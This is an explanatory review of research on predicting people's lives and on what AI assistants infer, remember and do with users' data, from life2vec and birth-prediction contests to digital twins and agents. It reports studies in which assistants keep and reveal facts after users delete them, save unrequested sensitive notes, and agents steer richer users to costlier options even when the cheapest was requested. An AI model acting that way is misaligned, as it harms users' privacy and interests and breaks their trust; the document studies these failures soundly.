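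If 4,000 people in 100,000 die, and the model is right about 78.8% of both those who die and those who survive, it predicts death for 3,152 people who die and 20,352 who survive. This means 87% of its predictions of death are wrong.

The real model probably does better than that. The supplement to the journal version, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), also reports F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*):

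| Model | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 78.8% | 0.44 |
| Recurrent network, same sequences | 77.8% | 0.40 |
| Simpler network, counts of tokens | 76.8% | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, counts of tokens | 63.9% | 0.20 |
| Age and sex only | 55.5% | 0.16 |

Together, that F1 and life2vec's balanced accuracy imply a precision between 28% and 36%, so about two in three of its predictions of death are wrong. Christina Silcox, a health-policy researcher, said of these predictions in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, "I would not quit my job and go to the Bahamas based on this." The supplement also reports a similar balanced accuracy, 73%, for predicting who would leave Denmark, but the F1 is 0.13, which implies a precision of only 7% or 8%.

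The registers clearly contain far more information about death than age and sex do. There is weaker evidence that a model needs to process a life as a text to extract that information. A network given only token counts came within two points of life2vec. Savcisens and colleagues report that life2vec beat the best alternative by 11%, but that is a relative gain on a different measure, a kind of correlation.

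### Births, diagnoses and bank accounts

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test of this approach so far, a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. One part of the contest used a long-running survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and the other used government registers covering about six million.

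| | Had a child | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best survey model | 22% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Best register model | 15% | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |

Both winners were ensembles of decision trees, a well-established method. A model in the style of life2vec scored 0.57 on the registers, as did a language model that one team had trained on written-out life histories. The teams did this work in 2024, so a current language model might do better.

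The winners' F1 scores were about three times those of a basic demographic model, but this exaggerates their lead. The basic model flagged only people whose estimated chance of having a child was above 50%, a level few people reach when the base rate is 15%. Several teams instead chose the cut-off that gave the best F1.

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M on the health records of about 400,000 British volunteers to forecast more than 1,000 diseases. In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained a model on bank transactions and location records from 100,000 customers. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on surveys that follow the same people for years. The model's task is to predict the next event in a person's life and their age when it happens.

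| Task | Large model | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M: diagnoses in the first year after 60 | 17% right | 12–13% (age and sex) |
| EventGPT: first transaction of a given kind next month | AUC 0.79–0.92 | AUC 0.79–0.88 (event frequencies) |
| EventGPT: taking up a bank product next month | AUC 0.787 | AUC 0.808 (hand-made summaries) |
| LifeSentence: next event and age | 35% right | Under 18% (next-best model) |

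LifeSentence has the largest lead, and it does worst between the ages of 20 and 30, when many events happen close together. Its task is easier than most forecasts in one respect, because something always happens next, while a forecaster usually also has to predict whether anything will happen.

At most 0.4% of EventGPT's customers make one of these first transactions in a given month. Even with an AUC of 0.92, and assuming normally distributed scores, about seven in eight flags would be wrong if the cut-off wrongly flagged 1% of the other customers.

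### Why the predictions stop improving

A model's average squared error has two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(E[Y \mid X]-f(X))^2\big]$$

*Y* is the outcome, *X* is the available data and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. The first part of the error is how much outcomes differ among people with identical records, because of chance or causes the records leave out. No algorithm can reduce it without new information. The second part is the gap between *f*(*X*) and the best possible prediction from *X*, which more examples or a better method can close.

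A shortage of examples could explain much of the result in the Fragile Families Challenge, where teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families and six times as many variables as families. But it explains little of the Dutch result. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on a sample the size of the survey and got an F1 of 0.50. Training on about 4,000 times as many people raised the F1 to 0.59, and most of that gain came from the first 100,000 people.

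Better methods might still help, but very different methods scored nearly the same at predicting births, and combining them did not improve the score. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents. The choice of method mattered more for predicting deaths in Denmark, where neural networks beat logistic regression by a wide margin.

There is stronger evidence that missing information limits prediction. The survey asked people whether and when they intended to have a child, which the registers don't record. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64, and most of the 69 survey submissions failed to beat it. Some of the survey's advantage over the registers comes from its higher base rate. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, barely above the register model's 0.59, but it also made smaller errors than the register model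 on the same people. Delphi-2M also lacked useful information, and it forecast diabetes less well than a single blood test that doctors already use.

Information can also be missing because nobody thought to collect it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out why the teams had failed. They concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that researchers should expect such outcomes to be unpredictable.

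Chance is the hardest explanation to test, because any unmeasured cause looks like chance. Researchers can estimate its effect on births because doctors know roughly how often couples conceive and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone's intentions were known and never changed, so that only biology and failed contraception were random. The best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

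So biological chance explains some of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score, but probably not most of it. But the survey's test group had only 395 people, and at the lower end of that range the margins of error for the ceiling and the best model overlap. The simulation also leaves out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, and including them would lower the ceiling.

The limit on accuracy also depends on how precise the forecast has to be. If a couple has a 20% chance of conceiving each month, the chance that they don't conceive is 51% over three months but only 0.2% over 27 months (0.8²⁷). Someone who knows the couple is trying can be confident of a pregnancy within two or three years, but can do little better than chance at predicting whether it will happen in the next three months.

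### Would minute-by-minute data help?

A company that runs a platform could object that registers and surveys are the wrong kind of record, because they don't show what a person searched for, whom they stopped messaging or how long they looked at a photo of a baby.

The Dutch contest gives this reply some support. Intentions mattered most in that contest, and people reveal their intentions through their phones. Users of the Flo app stated that they wanted to get pregnant, and Meta received their answers. Searches could also show an intention changing, which a yearly survey would miss.

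Banks provide the closest public test, because their records are time-stamped and cover most days of a customer's life. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the financial company Revolut that learned from 24 billion events and improved on earlier methods for credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks. But *CADENCE* (2026) points out that the model's gain was modest in predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the next month, and that making the model 100 times larger barely helped. At Nubank, a Brazilian bank, a similar model raised the AUC for predicting loan defaults by 1.25%, according to *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025). That gain was enough for the bank to use the model on more than 100 million customers. EventGPT had location records as well as payments, but it was still worse than hand-made summaries at predicting who would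 take up a bank product.

These results make it unlikely that more detail alone would make forecasts much more accurate. Searches and messages could still improve them a lot, because they reveal people's thoughts as well as their transactions. No platform appears to have published a test of how well its own data predict births, layoffs or evictions.

Detailed data should help most in predicting events that are already under way. Delphi-2M's average AUC falls from 0.76 for the next diagnosis, which often follows an illness that began weeks earlier, to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Life2vec also correctly predicted a smaller share of the deaths late in its four-year window than of those early in it.

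### Traits, routines, slow changes and sudden events

Results vary with the kind of fact a model predicts. The scores below use different measures, so they show a rough pattern rather than a ranking.

| Kind of fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable trait | Gender, from Facebook Likes | AUC 0.93 |
| Stable trait | A teenager's grit, from family surveys | R² about 0.05 |
| Routine | A bank customer making no transactions next month | AUC 0.93 |
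| Slow change | Next diagnosis, from health records | AUC 0.76 |
| Slow change | Material hardship, from family surveys | R² about 0.2 |
| Sudden event | Eviction or a caregiver's layoff, from family surveys | R² about 0.05 |

Stable traits are often the easiest to predict, because old data about them stay accurate. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and educational attainment about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But a stable trait such as grit can still be hard to predict, because a trait also has to leave traces in the data and researchers have to be able to measure it reliably.

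Models can score well on routine behavior by predicting that nothing will change. For example, many customers who make no transactions in a given month probably stopped using the account earlier. Predictions of where people will be an hour from now succeed mostly for the same reason.

Slow changes are moderately predictable because they build on conditions already in the records, such as low income or an earlier illness. A layoff, by contrast, may depend on a decision the employer hasn't made yet, which no record of the worker's life can include.

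Death can come gradually or suddenly. Delphi-2M predicted death as the next event with an AUC of 0.97, partly because illnesses often precede it. Savcisens and colleagues list five deaths from the cases where life2vec had most confidently predicted survival: two accidents, a brain cancer, a cervical cancer and a heart attack.

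## What do AI assistants infer about their users?

People reveal a lot about their lives when they ask AI assistants for help with a job application, a symptom or a quarrel. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a language model to label the 1.24 million messages, and it flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. Of the flagged messages, 25% concerned work or education, 19% habits and 12% the person's state of mind, while only 1.5% concerned age and 0.3% gender. The model was prompted to treat whatever people asked about as applying to them, so it may have counted some questions that users asked out of curiosity or for somebody else.

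A company that runs an assistant therefore holds many facts about users' offline lives that it never had to infer. To test what a model could infer from users' other messages, Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. They also left out users with very few messages, leaving 1,057 people. Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

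The study scores these guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall. For women, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. The F1 for men was 0.84. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.76, weighted toward men because there were more of them.

| Trait | F1, always the commonest answer | F1, classifier trained on wording and style | F1, Llama 3.3 | Accuracy, Llama 3.3 |
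|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 76% |
| Age (4 brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 52% |

Always answering "India" would have been right for 43% of people, "male" for 66%, and "25 to 34" for 40%. The model's F1 for country is higher than its accuracy because wrong answers outside the four countries, such as placing a Pakistani in the United States, lowered recall for the person's actual country but did not lower any country's precision.

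Some of the success in predicting users' countries may have required little inference. Many Brazilians revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. Place names may also have remained in the messages. The paper's introduction describes software that removed them, but its methods section presents that software as a tool for counting disclosures, and the software covered only English.

Longer message histories improved the model's predictions of age and country but hardly improved those of gender. The model got gender right for 73% of people from the first 5% of their messages, and for 76% from their whole history.

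### Whom the model got wrong

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 73%. The model placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group.

It also missed 47% of the Pakistanis and 25% of the Nigerians. The misses come to about 140 people. Zaman and Garimella write in places that the model labelled all of them American or British, but their tables show that it placed only 113 users from all four countries in the US or UK. It wrongly labelled about 60 others as Indian.

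The researchers found four recurring assumptions in a sample of 600 of the model's explanations: people who ask technical questions are men, people with technical skills live in the West, people who write fluent English are American, and people with contemporary interests are young. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it produced its answer, but these assumptions fit the errors. If most of the programmers in a group are men, the first assumption raises the model's overall accuracy but leads it to misidentify the women as men.

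### Chats compared with searches and videos

For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. The model made separate guesses from each source, with these F1 scores:

| Trait | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
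| Religion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Monthly income | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Chats were the best source for age, education and voting, and searches were best for the other three traits. But the sample is small, and 174 of the 212 people were men, so always guessing "man" would score 0.74 on gender. Google's lead over ChatGPT on that trait reflects a difference of three women, since the model identified 23 of the 38 women from their searches and 20 from their chats.

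The study gives no simple baseline for the other traits in this group. If 80% of the group were Hindu, as in India as a whole, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71 on religion, the same as the model scored using chats. The model scored higher using YouTube searches, largely because people looked up prayers and rituals, which comes close to stating their religion.

The evidence indicates that a chat history reveals roughly as much about these traits as a search history. It doesn't show what ChatGPT itself infers about its users, because the researchers used a different model and instructed it to predict the traits.

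### How an assistant keeps a picture of someone

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a meal plan and mentions that she was just diagnosed with diabetes. The assistant can use this fact for the rest of the conversation because its software sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one. The combined text is called the *context*.

Suppose a user's messages in March reveal that she has diabetes, and in June she starts a new conversation to ask for a restaurant recommendation. The model doesn't automatically have the March messages, but the software can supply the fact in two ways. It may have saved a short note in March, such as "User has diabetes", and now add it to the context, or it may search her old chats and add the relevant passages. The model also computes an internal representation of the conversation, which may encode traits that nobody has written down.

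Companies have been letting their AI assistants draw on more information about users. Since May 2026, ChatGPT's default model has used more information from past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users can see some of the context ChatGPT used to personalise an answer.

### What the saved notes contain

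*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their chat histories. In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no request to remember anything. About 7% of the notes held information that EU law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy is not to save such details unless the user asks.

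The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, compare each note with the user's full history:

| Support for the note in the user's chats | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

One user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o rated this note as logically inferred. Another user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some notes in the bottom group came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see, so the share of notes that ChatGPT made up is probably below 4%.

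These figures are often better than those for ad profiles, but the test was easier, because Dash and colleagues checked the notes against what people had typed, not against the facts of their lives. A man who describes his father's symptoms as if they were his own would get a well-supported note about an illness he doesn't have. Notes also go out of date, as pregnancy labels do. One note in the study recorded that the user was preparing for a job interview, which would have stopped being true within weeks.

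The 84% figure in the abstract is the average share of a note's words that appear somewhere in the user's history. This is a looser measure than the abstract's claim that 84% of the notes are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, because a note can be false even if the user has used every word in it.

Users can't always check these records. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) opened free accounts with five assistants for two invented people in June and July 2026. In ordinary chats, they disclosed 83 facts about each person without asking the assistants to remember anything. They deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and compared the page that shows users their memories with each assistant's answers to questions such as "What do you remember about me?" Later they deleted the saved memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

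| Assistant | Facts stored | Facts on the memory page | Direct questions answered after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 1% |

(Replika's storage figure is calculated from the average for all five.) Gemini revealed a few facts after deletion when the researchers asked less directly. Some answers after deletion could be lucky guesses, since a fact like relationship status has few possible values. Chance is a poor explanation for others, such as ChatGPT's mentions of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a US work visa.

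The percentages for each company are rough because the test used only two invented people. The test also covers only facts that users had stated, so it measures how well assistants retain information rather than how well they infer it. Still, the results mean that an audit based on the memory page, like the audits of Facebook's ad preferences, would miss much of what the system can use.

### Looking for the user inside the model

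A language model converts a conversation into long lists of numbers, much as a recommender turns a person's history into an embedding. To find out whether the lists encode anything about the user, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts, for example, the user's age group from those numbers.

Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model, to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98 when the researchers prompted the model about the user. The researchers took this as evidence that the model represents the user internally.

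*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on that reading. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the conversations, without a language model, scored 0.91 to 0.98. The users were role-played, and their messages were full of cues. The probes could therefore have succeeded by detecting this wording, even if the model had inferred nothing about the user. The model may still infer the trait, but showing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal it.

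The same problem affects other high scores. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes reached 100% accuracy on users' short introductions, but some of those introductions stated the trait outright.

Changing a model's internal numbers is a more demanding test than reading them. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how to do this for 13 user attributes in three open models. To make a model treat a young user as an old one, for instance, researchers average its internal numbers over conversations with old users, subtract the average for young users, and add the difference to the model's numbers as it writes its answer. If the answer then changes to suit an older person, the model can use a representation of age. This wouldn't show that the model had inferred any particular user's age correctly.

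### When the assistant can open the e-mail

Assistants need to infer less once people connect their accounts. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents designed to work with people's e-mail, calendars and payments. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's products, told the Financial Times that the company wants an agent capable of "helping you across everything in your life", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), one of the first tasks OpenAI suggested was to look through the user's calendar and prepare a briefing on upcoming client meetings.

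In May 2026, OpenAI began letting some US subscribers link ChatGPT to their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, as Quartz (2026) reported. ChatGPT can analyse balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't move money.

Purchases on Amazon told researchers almost nothing about who had lost a job. An assistant could learn of a layoff in several ways:

| What the assistant has | Route to the layoff |
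|---|---|
| A request for help replying to a redundancy letter | Told |
| The redundancy letter, in a connected inbox | Linkage |
| A bank account where the salary has stopped | Linkage to the payments, inference of the layoff |
| A sudden run of questions about CVs | Inference |
| Last year's chats, before the employer had decided anything | Forecast |

The first two routes require the system to interpret a document correctly, which current models do well. The third can lead to a wrong inference because salary deposits also stop when someone retires, takes unpaid leave or changes banks. Only the last requires predicting a future event, and access to an inbox may not help much with that.

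Connected accounts also give assistants facts about other people. An inbox can contain a mother's hospital letter or a friend's travel plans, and an assistant could wrongly attribute them to the account's owner, just as a data broker can attach a true record to the wrong person. Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published a test of how often its assistant makes this mistake.

Meta already uses people's conversations with its assistant to choose which ads to show them. Jarin and colleagues warn that companies could use assistants' stored memories in the same way.

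### Can a model predict one person's answers?

If an assistant has a good picture of someone, it should be able to predict what that person will say or choose. Researchers test this with "digital twins", which are language models given a lot of information about one real person and then asked to answer new questions as that person would.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and the researchers tested how well models could predict their withheld answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

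| Information given to the model | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey responses | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey responses | 72.8% |
| *Participants repeating their own answers after two weeks* | *79.5%* |

People don't answer consistently, so 79.5% is a more sensible target than 100%. A model given only someone's demographics gets three quarters of the way to that target. Adding the interview closes nearly half of the remaining gap, and the interview and surveys together close about two thirds. The extra information also improved predictions of personality, but not of choices in economic games with money at stake.

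In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.83.

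| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| *Random answers, no model* | *0.629* | *0.00* |

An accuracy of 0.75 is only slightly better than the 0.73 scored by a model with no information about the person. The correlations are more informative because they measure whether a twin ranks its person correctly relative to others. The 500 answers clearly improved the correlations, which are still weak.

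*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared twins with the even simpler rule of predicting everyone else's average answer to the same question. The rule beat the twins in all four data sets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. It had an advantage because it used other people's answers to the new question, which the twins didn't have. But a company with millions of users often has such averages, so its picture of an individual is useful only if it improves on them.

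To see what the twins were missing, suppose people's average support for a fuel tax is 40 out of 100, and Ben's is 70. Some of that 30-point difference is noise, which would vanish if he answered again next month. Some may reflect a habit of giving high ratings to everything. The rest is Ben's own view of fuel taxes.

Ahn and colleagues separated these parts using people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Noise accounted for 39% of the variation around the average answers, general habits for 6%, and stable opinions on particular questions for 55%. The twins captured about a tenth of the variation from stable opinions, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of it.

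The twins captured about a quarter of people's stable, question-specific differences on ten questions about policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. They presumably did better on the policy questions because a person's politics is a good guide to the answers.

The models also did not use all the information they had. A standard statistical method, trained on the same personal records and on other people's answers to the new questions, explained 15% of the variation around the average answers, compared with 5% for the twins. This helps explain why, in Park and colleagues' study, a model trained on other participants' answers to the target questions reached 75.2%, more than any model without that training. Some of its gain may have come from learning what people usually answer.

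With less personal information, models tend to rely on generalisations. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) had four models simulate people's answers from their demographics alone. On American attitudes, the models at best matched a table of the most common answer for each demographic group. On a survey of values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest simple method. They also exaggerated the differences between groups. People's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their real answers about confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' simulated answers. Larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

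A few relevant answers can also account for much of a model's accuracy. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026), three models filled in missing answers to two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles. They mostly beat a rule that copied the person's answer to the most similar question. The models became less accurate as the number of known answers fell, and in one survey their accuracy dropped to that of the copying rule.

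An assistant usually has its user's writing, not their questionnaire answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could use a person's text to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. Many of the predictions had a low average error simply because they stayed close to typical scores, which are roughly right for most people but don't show how one person differs from another. GPT-4 did best, but it clearly beat such generic predictions only on certain traits.

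## What carries over from ad systems to AI agents?

An AI agent that books trips or answers e-mail for someone needs a *situational model*, a working picture of who the person is, what circumstances they are in and what they will do next. Ad systems never needed one. A company could profit from scores that beat chance by a little, whereas an agent that acts on a wrong guess about an illness or a salary fails one particular person. Still, ad systems provide the longest record of companies working out people's lives from data, and that record suggests an argument about agents:

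1. Platforms' most specific knowledge of people's lives came from access to records.
2. What platforms inferred was useful for ranking groups but unreliable about individuals.
3. Platforms checked few of their inferences about offline facts against the truth.
4. AI agents resemble ad systems in the ways that produced these results.
5. So an agent's picture of a person will depend more on what it may read than on how clever it is.

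People who draw this lesson often leave out step 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Do the first three premises hold?

The lawsuits support premise 1. Meta received the day of a Flo user's cycle because the app sent it. But lawsuits are lopsided evidence. Privacy law mostly concerns data collection, so plaintiffs seek proof of what a company collected and seldom need the outputs of its ranking models. Inference may look rare partly because few people have sued over it.

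A recent experiment outside advertising found a similar pattern. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that read the contacts, calendar, current location and up to ten photos on 465 people's phones. Language models then produced five statements about each person. One statement gave a person's car insurer, car model and policy number. The system must have read the policy number in a document, since nobody could infer it from a person's habits. Another statement described a homeowner with a "moderate to high income" in a suburb, the kind of guess data brokers have sold for years.

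Participants rated 49% of the statements accurate, 17% somewhat accurate and 31% inaccurate to some degree. A third of the errors were wrong assumptions about income, often because the person lived in an area richer than they were. Radway and colleagues conclude that their system is more accurate than brokers, who scored 24% on men in a given age range. The comparison doesn't work because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, while the app could produce whichever statements seemed most likely to be right, and about a quarter of its statements concerned "the user or someone close to them".

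Premise 2 needs an exception for traits such as gender, which models often infer correctly for individuals. It holds much better for circumstances such as income, divorce or job loss.

Premise 3 is true only of offline facts. Ad platforms constantly check their click and purchase forecasts, and Google surveys volunteers to test its estimates of shop visits. For most other inferences, outsiders know only that companies haven't published a check. Meta or Google may have much better results than outsiders have seen, and both have a reason not to publish them, since proof that a model can detect illness would attract regulators' attention. The few internal results that have become public are unimpressive. ChatGPT's age prediction had a 12% error rate, according to a leak, and Cambridge Analytica staff doubted their own product. Neither example involves a large platform's ranking model, so they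 don't rule out better unpublished results at Meta or Google.

### Are agents like ad systems?

An ad model is trained to predict clicks, so its training doesn't reward distinguishing people who are divorcing from others who click on the same ads. Its failure to identify divorces is therefore poor evidence about how well a system designed to understand someone's life could identify them.

This objection is good for present facts but weaker for forecasts. The research teams that tried to predict evictions, births and deaths directly, using excellent records, still missed many of them. Changing a system's objective wouldn't supply the information those teams lacked.

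Language models can also combine clues explicitly. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest thing to a published situational model. The system reads e-mails or screenshots and writes statements about the user, such as "User is invited to friend's wedding". Each statement comes with a confidence score, the evidence for it and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. When new evidence arrives, the system finds related statements and revises them.

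Eighteen people let the system read their last 200 e-mails and judged 76% of a sample of its statements correct. A simpler version that treated each e-mail separately got 74%, so combining clues hardly affected accuracy. It did make the system's stated confidence more reliable. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that revised statements without searching for related ones scored 0.36.

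Even 0.17 is less impressive than it sounds. A system that attached 76% confidence to every statement would score

$$0.76 \times 0.24^2 + 0.24 \times 0.76^2 \approx 0.18$$

The confidence scores were most useful at the top of the scale, where every statement was correct. Some of the correct statements, such as that a person values their privacy, were true of almost everyone. The system's access also led to errors, such as when it treated a phishing e-mail as evidence of one participant's interests.

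An agent can ask questions, which an ad system almost never does. If the agent asks whether a trip is for work and the user answers, it doesn't have to infer the fact. Asking is therefore another form of access to information, although the agent needs some intelligence to judge which questions are worth interrupting the user for.

Agents can also see whether they were right. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used a month of screenshots from 20 people's phones to train models that predict a user's next eight actions, roughly the next two minutes. The training signal came from waiting to see what the person did. Another model then scored each prediction's similarity to the real actions from 0 to 1:

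| Model | Recent actions only | Plus retrieved history | Trained on the user's outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.26 | 0.27 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B (much smaller) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

This is the best evidence against step 5. More history added almost nothing until the researchers trained a model to use it. Even then the model was usually wrong. Only 17% of its predictions largely matched what the person did, or 26% where it was most confident. The feedback was also unusually good, because a phone records the user's next tap within seconds. An agent has no such record of whether its user is ill or about to lose a job.

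### Reading more or thinking harder

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) comes closest to testing the conclusion directly. The researchers gave three language models varying amounts of information about 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, ranging from 38 demographic answers alone to those 38 plus 728 others. The models then predicted each person's answers to 183 further questions. The researchers scored the predictions as in the digital-twin tests, by accuracy and by correlation with the participants' real answers.

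| Change | Effect on accuracy | Effect on correlation |
|---|---|---|
| From demographics to all the answers | +5.2 points | +0.22 |
| From the weakest model to the best, on average | +4.6 points | +0.04 |
| From answering directly to reasoning first | Under 2 points either way | −0.02 to +0.07 |
| From a written summary to the original answers | +0.8 to +7.2 points | 0.03 at most, either way |

More information about a person mattered about five times as much as a better model for telling people apart, but the two mattered about equally for accuracy. This was partly because a model that knew nothing about a person already scored about 65% by giving common answers. All three models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the test covered a narrow range of model ability. Including a frontier model might have widened the gap between the best and worst models.

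More information doesn't always help. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, predictions based on 500 answers were hardly more accurate than those based on demographics. The German questions came from the same survey as the background answers, so the background was more likely to be relevant. Someone's answers about their rent are more useful for predicting their housing costs than for predicting their opinion of a hiring algorithm.

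In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as agents, giving them access to the profiles or inboxes of 32 invented users and having them recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. Rich and poor users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", but eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to the richer users. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gap averaged $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

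Withholding the financial information shrank the flight gaps from $92–$198 to $17 or less. Withholding employment information, however, raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, as the model relied more on the financial details it still had. More capable models were no less prone to this. But the invented users had unusually clear-cut finances, and a rich traveller may want the better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap isn't harmful in itself. It is plainly harmful when the user has asked for the cheapest option, and even then some agents favoured more expensive ones.

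Step 5 therefore holds in a narrower form. An agent's access to records largely determines which of a person's circumstances it can know. Its training and reasoning determine how much it learns from those records and whether it can tell a fact from a guess.

### Influence without an accurate picture

A system can change what people do with very little information about them. Suppose half the users of a video app would choose cooking and half would choose football. A model that predicts "cooking" for everyone is right 50% of the time. If the app plays a cooking video by default and 80% of people keep watching, the same prediction is right 80% of the time, even though the model still has no information about individual users.

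Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of improving a prediction *learning* and *steering*. Let *R*(*a*, *b*) be the error of model *b* on people whose behaviour model *a* has influenced. Replacing *a* with *b* changes the error by

$$R(b,b)-R(a,a)=\underbrace{R(a,b)-R(a,a)}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{R(b,b)-R(a,b)}_{\text{steering}}$$

If the app's old model guessed at random, its error was 50%, so the learning term is zero and steering accounts for the entire 30-point improvement.

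Steering can also make a company overrate its own predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well a model's results carry over to new people when its predictions affect behaviour. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also finds that a model can learn less from the world the more it changes it.

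Recommenders have an incentive to steer users' interests. A cooking video might score 0.5 for someone with a mild interest in cooking and 0.9 for someone with a strong one. A system that turns a mild interest into a strong one raises its score, and standard engagement measures don't penalize the change.

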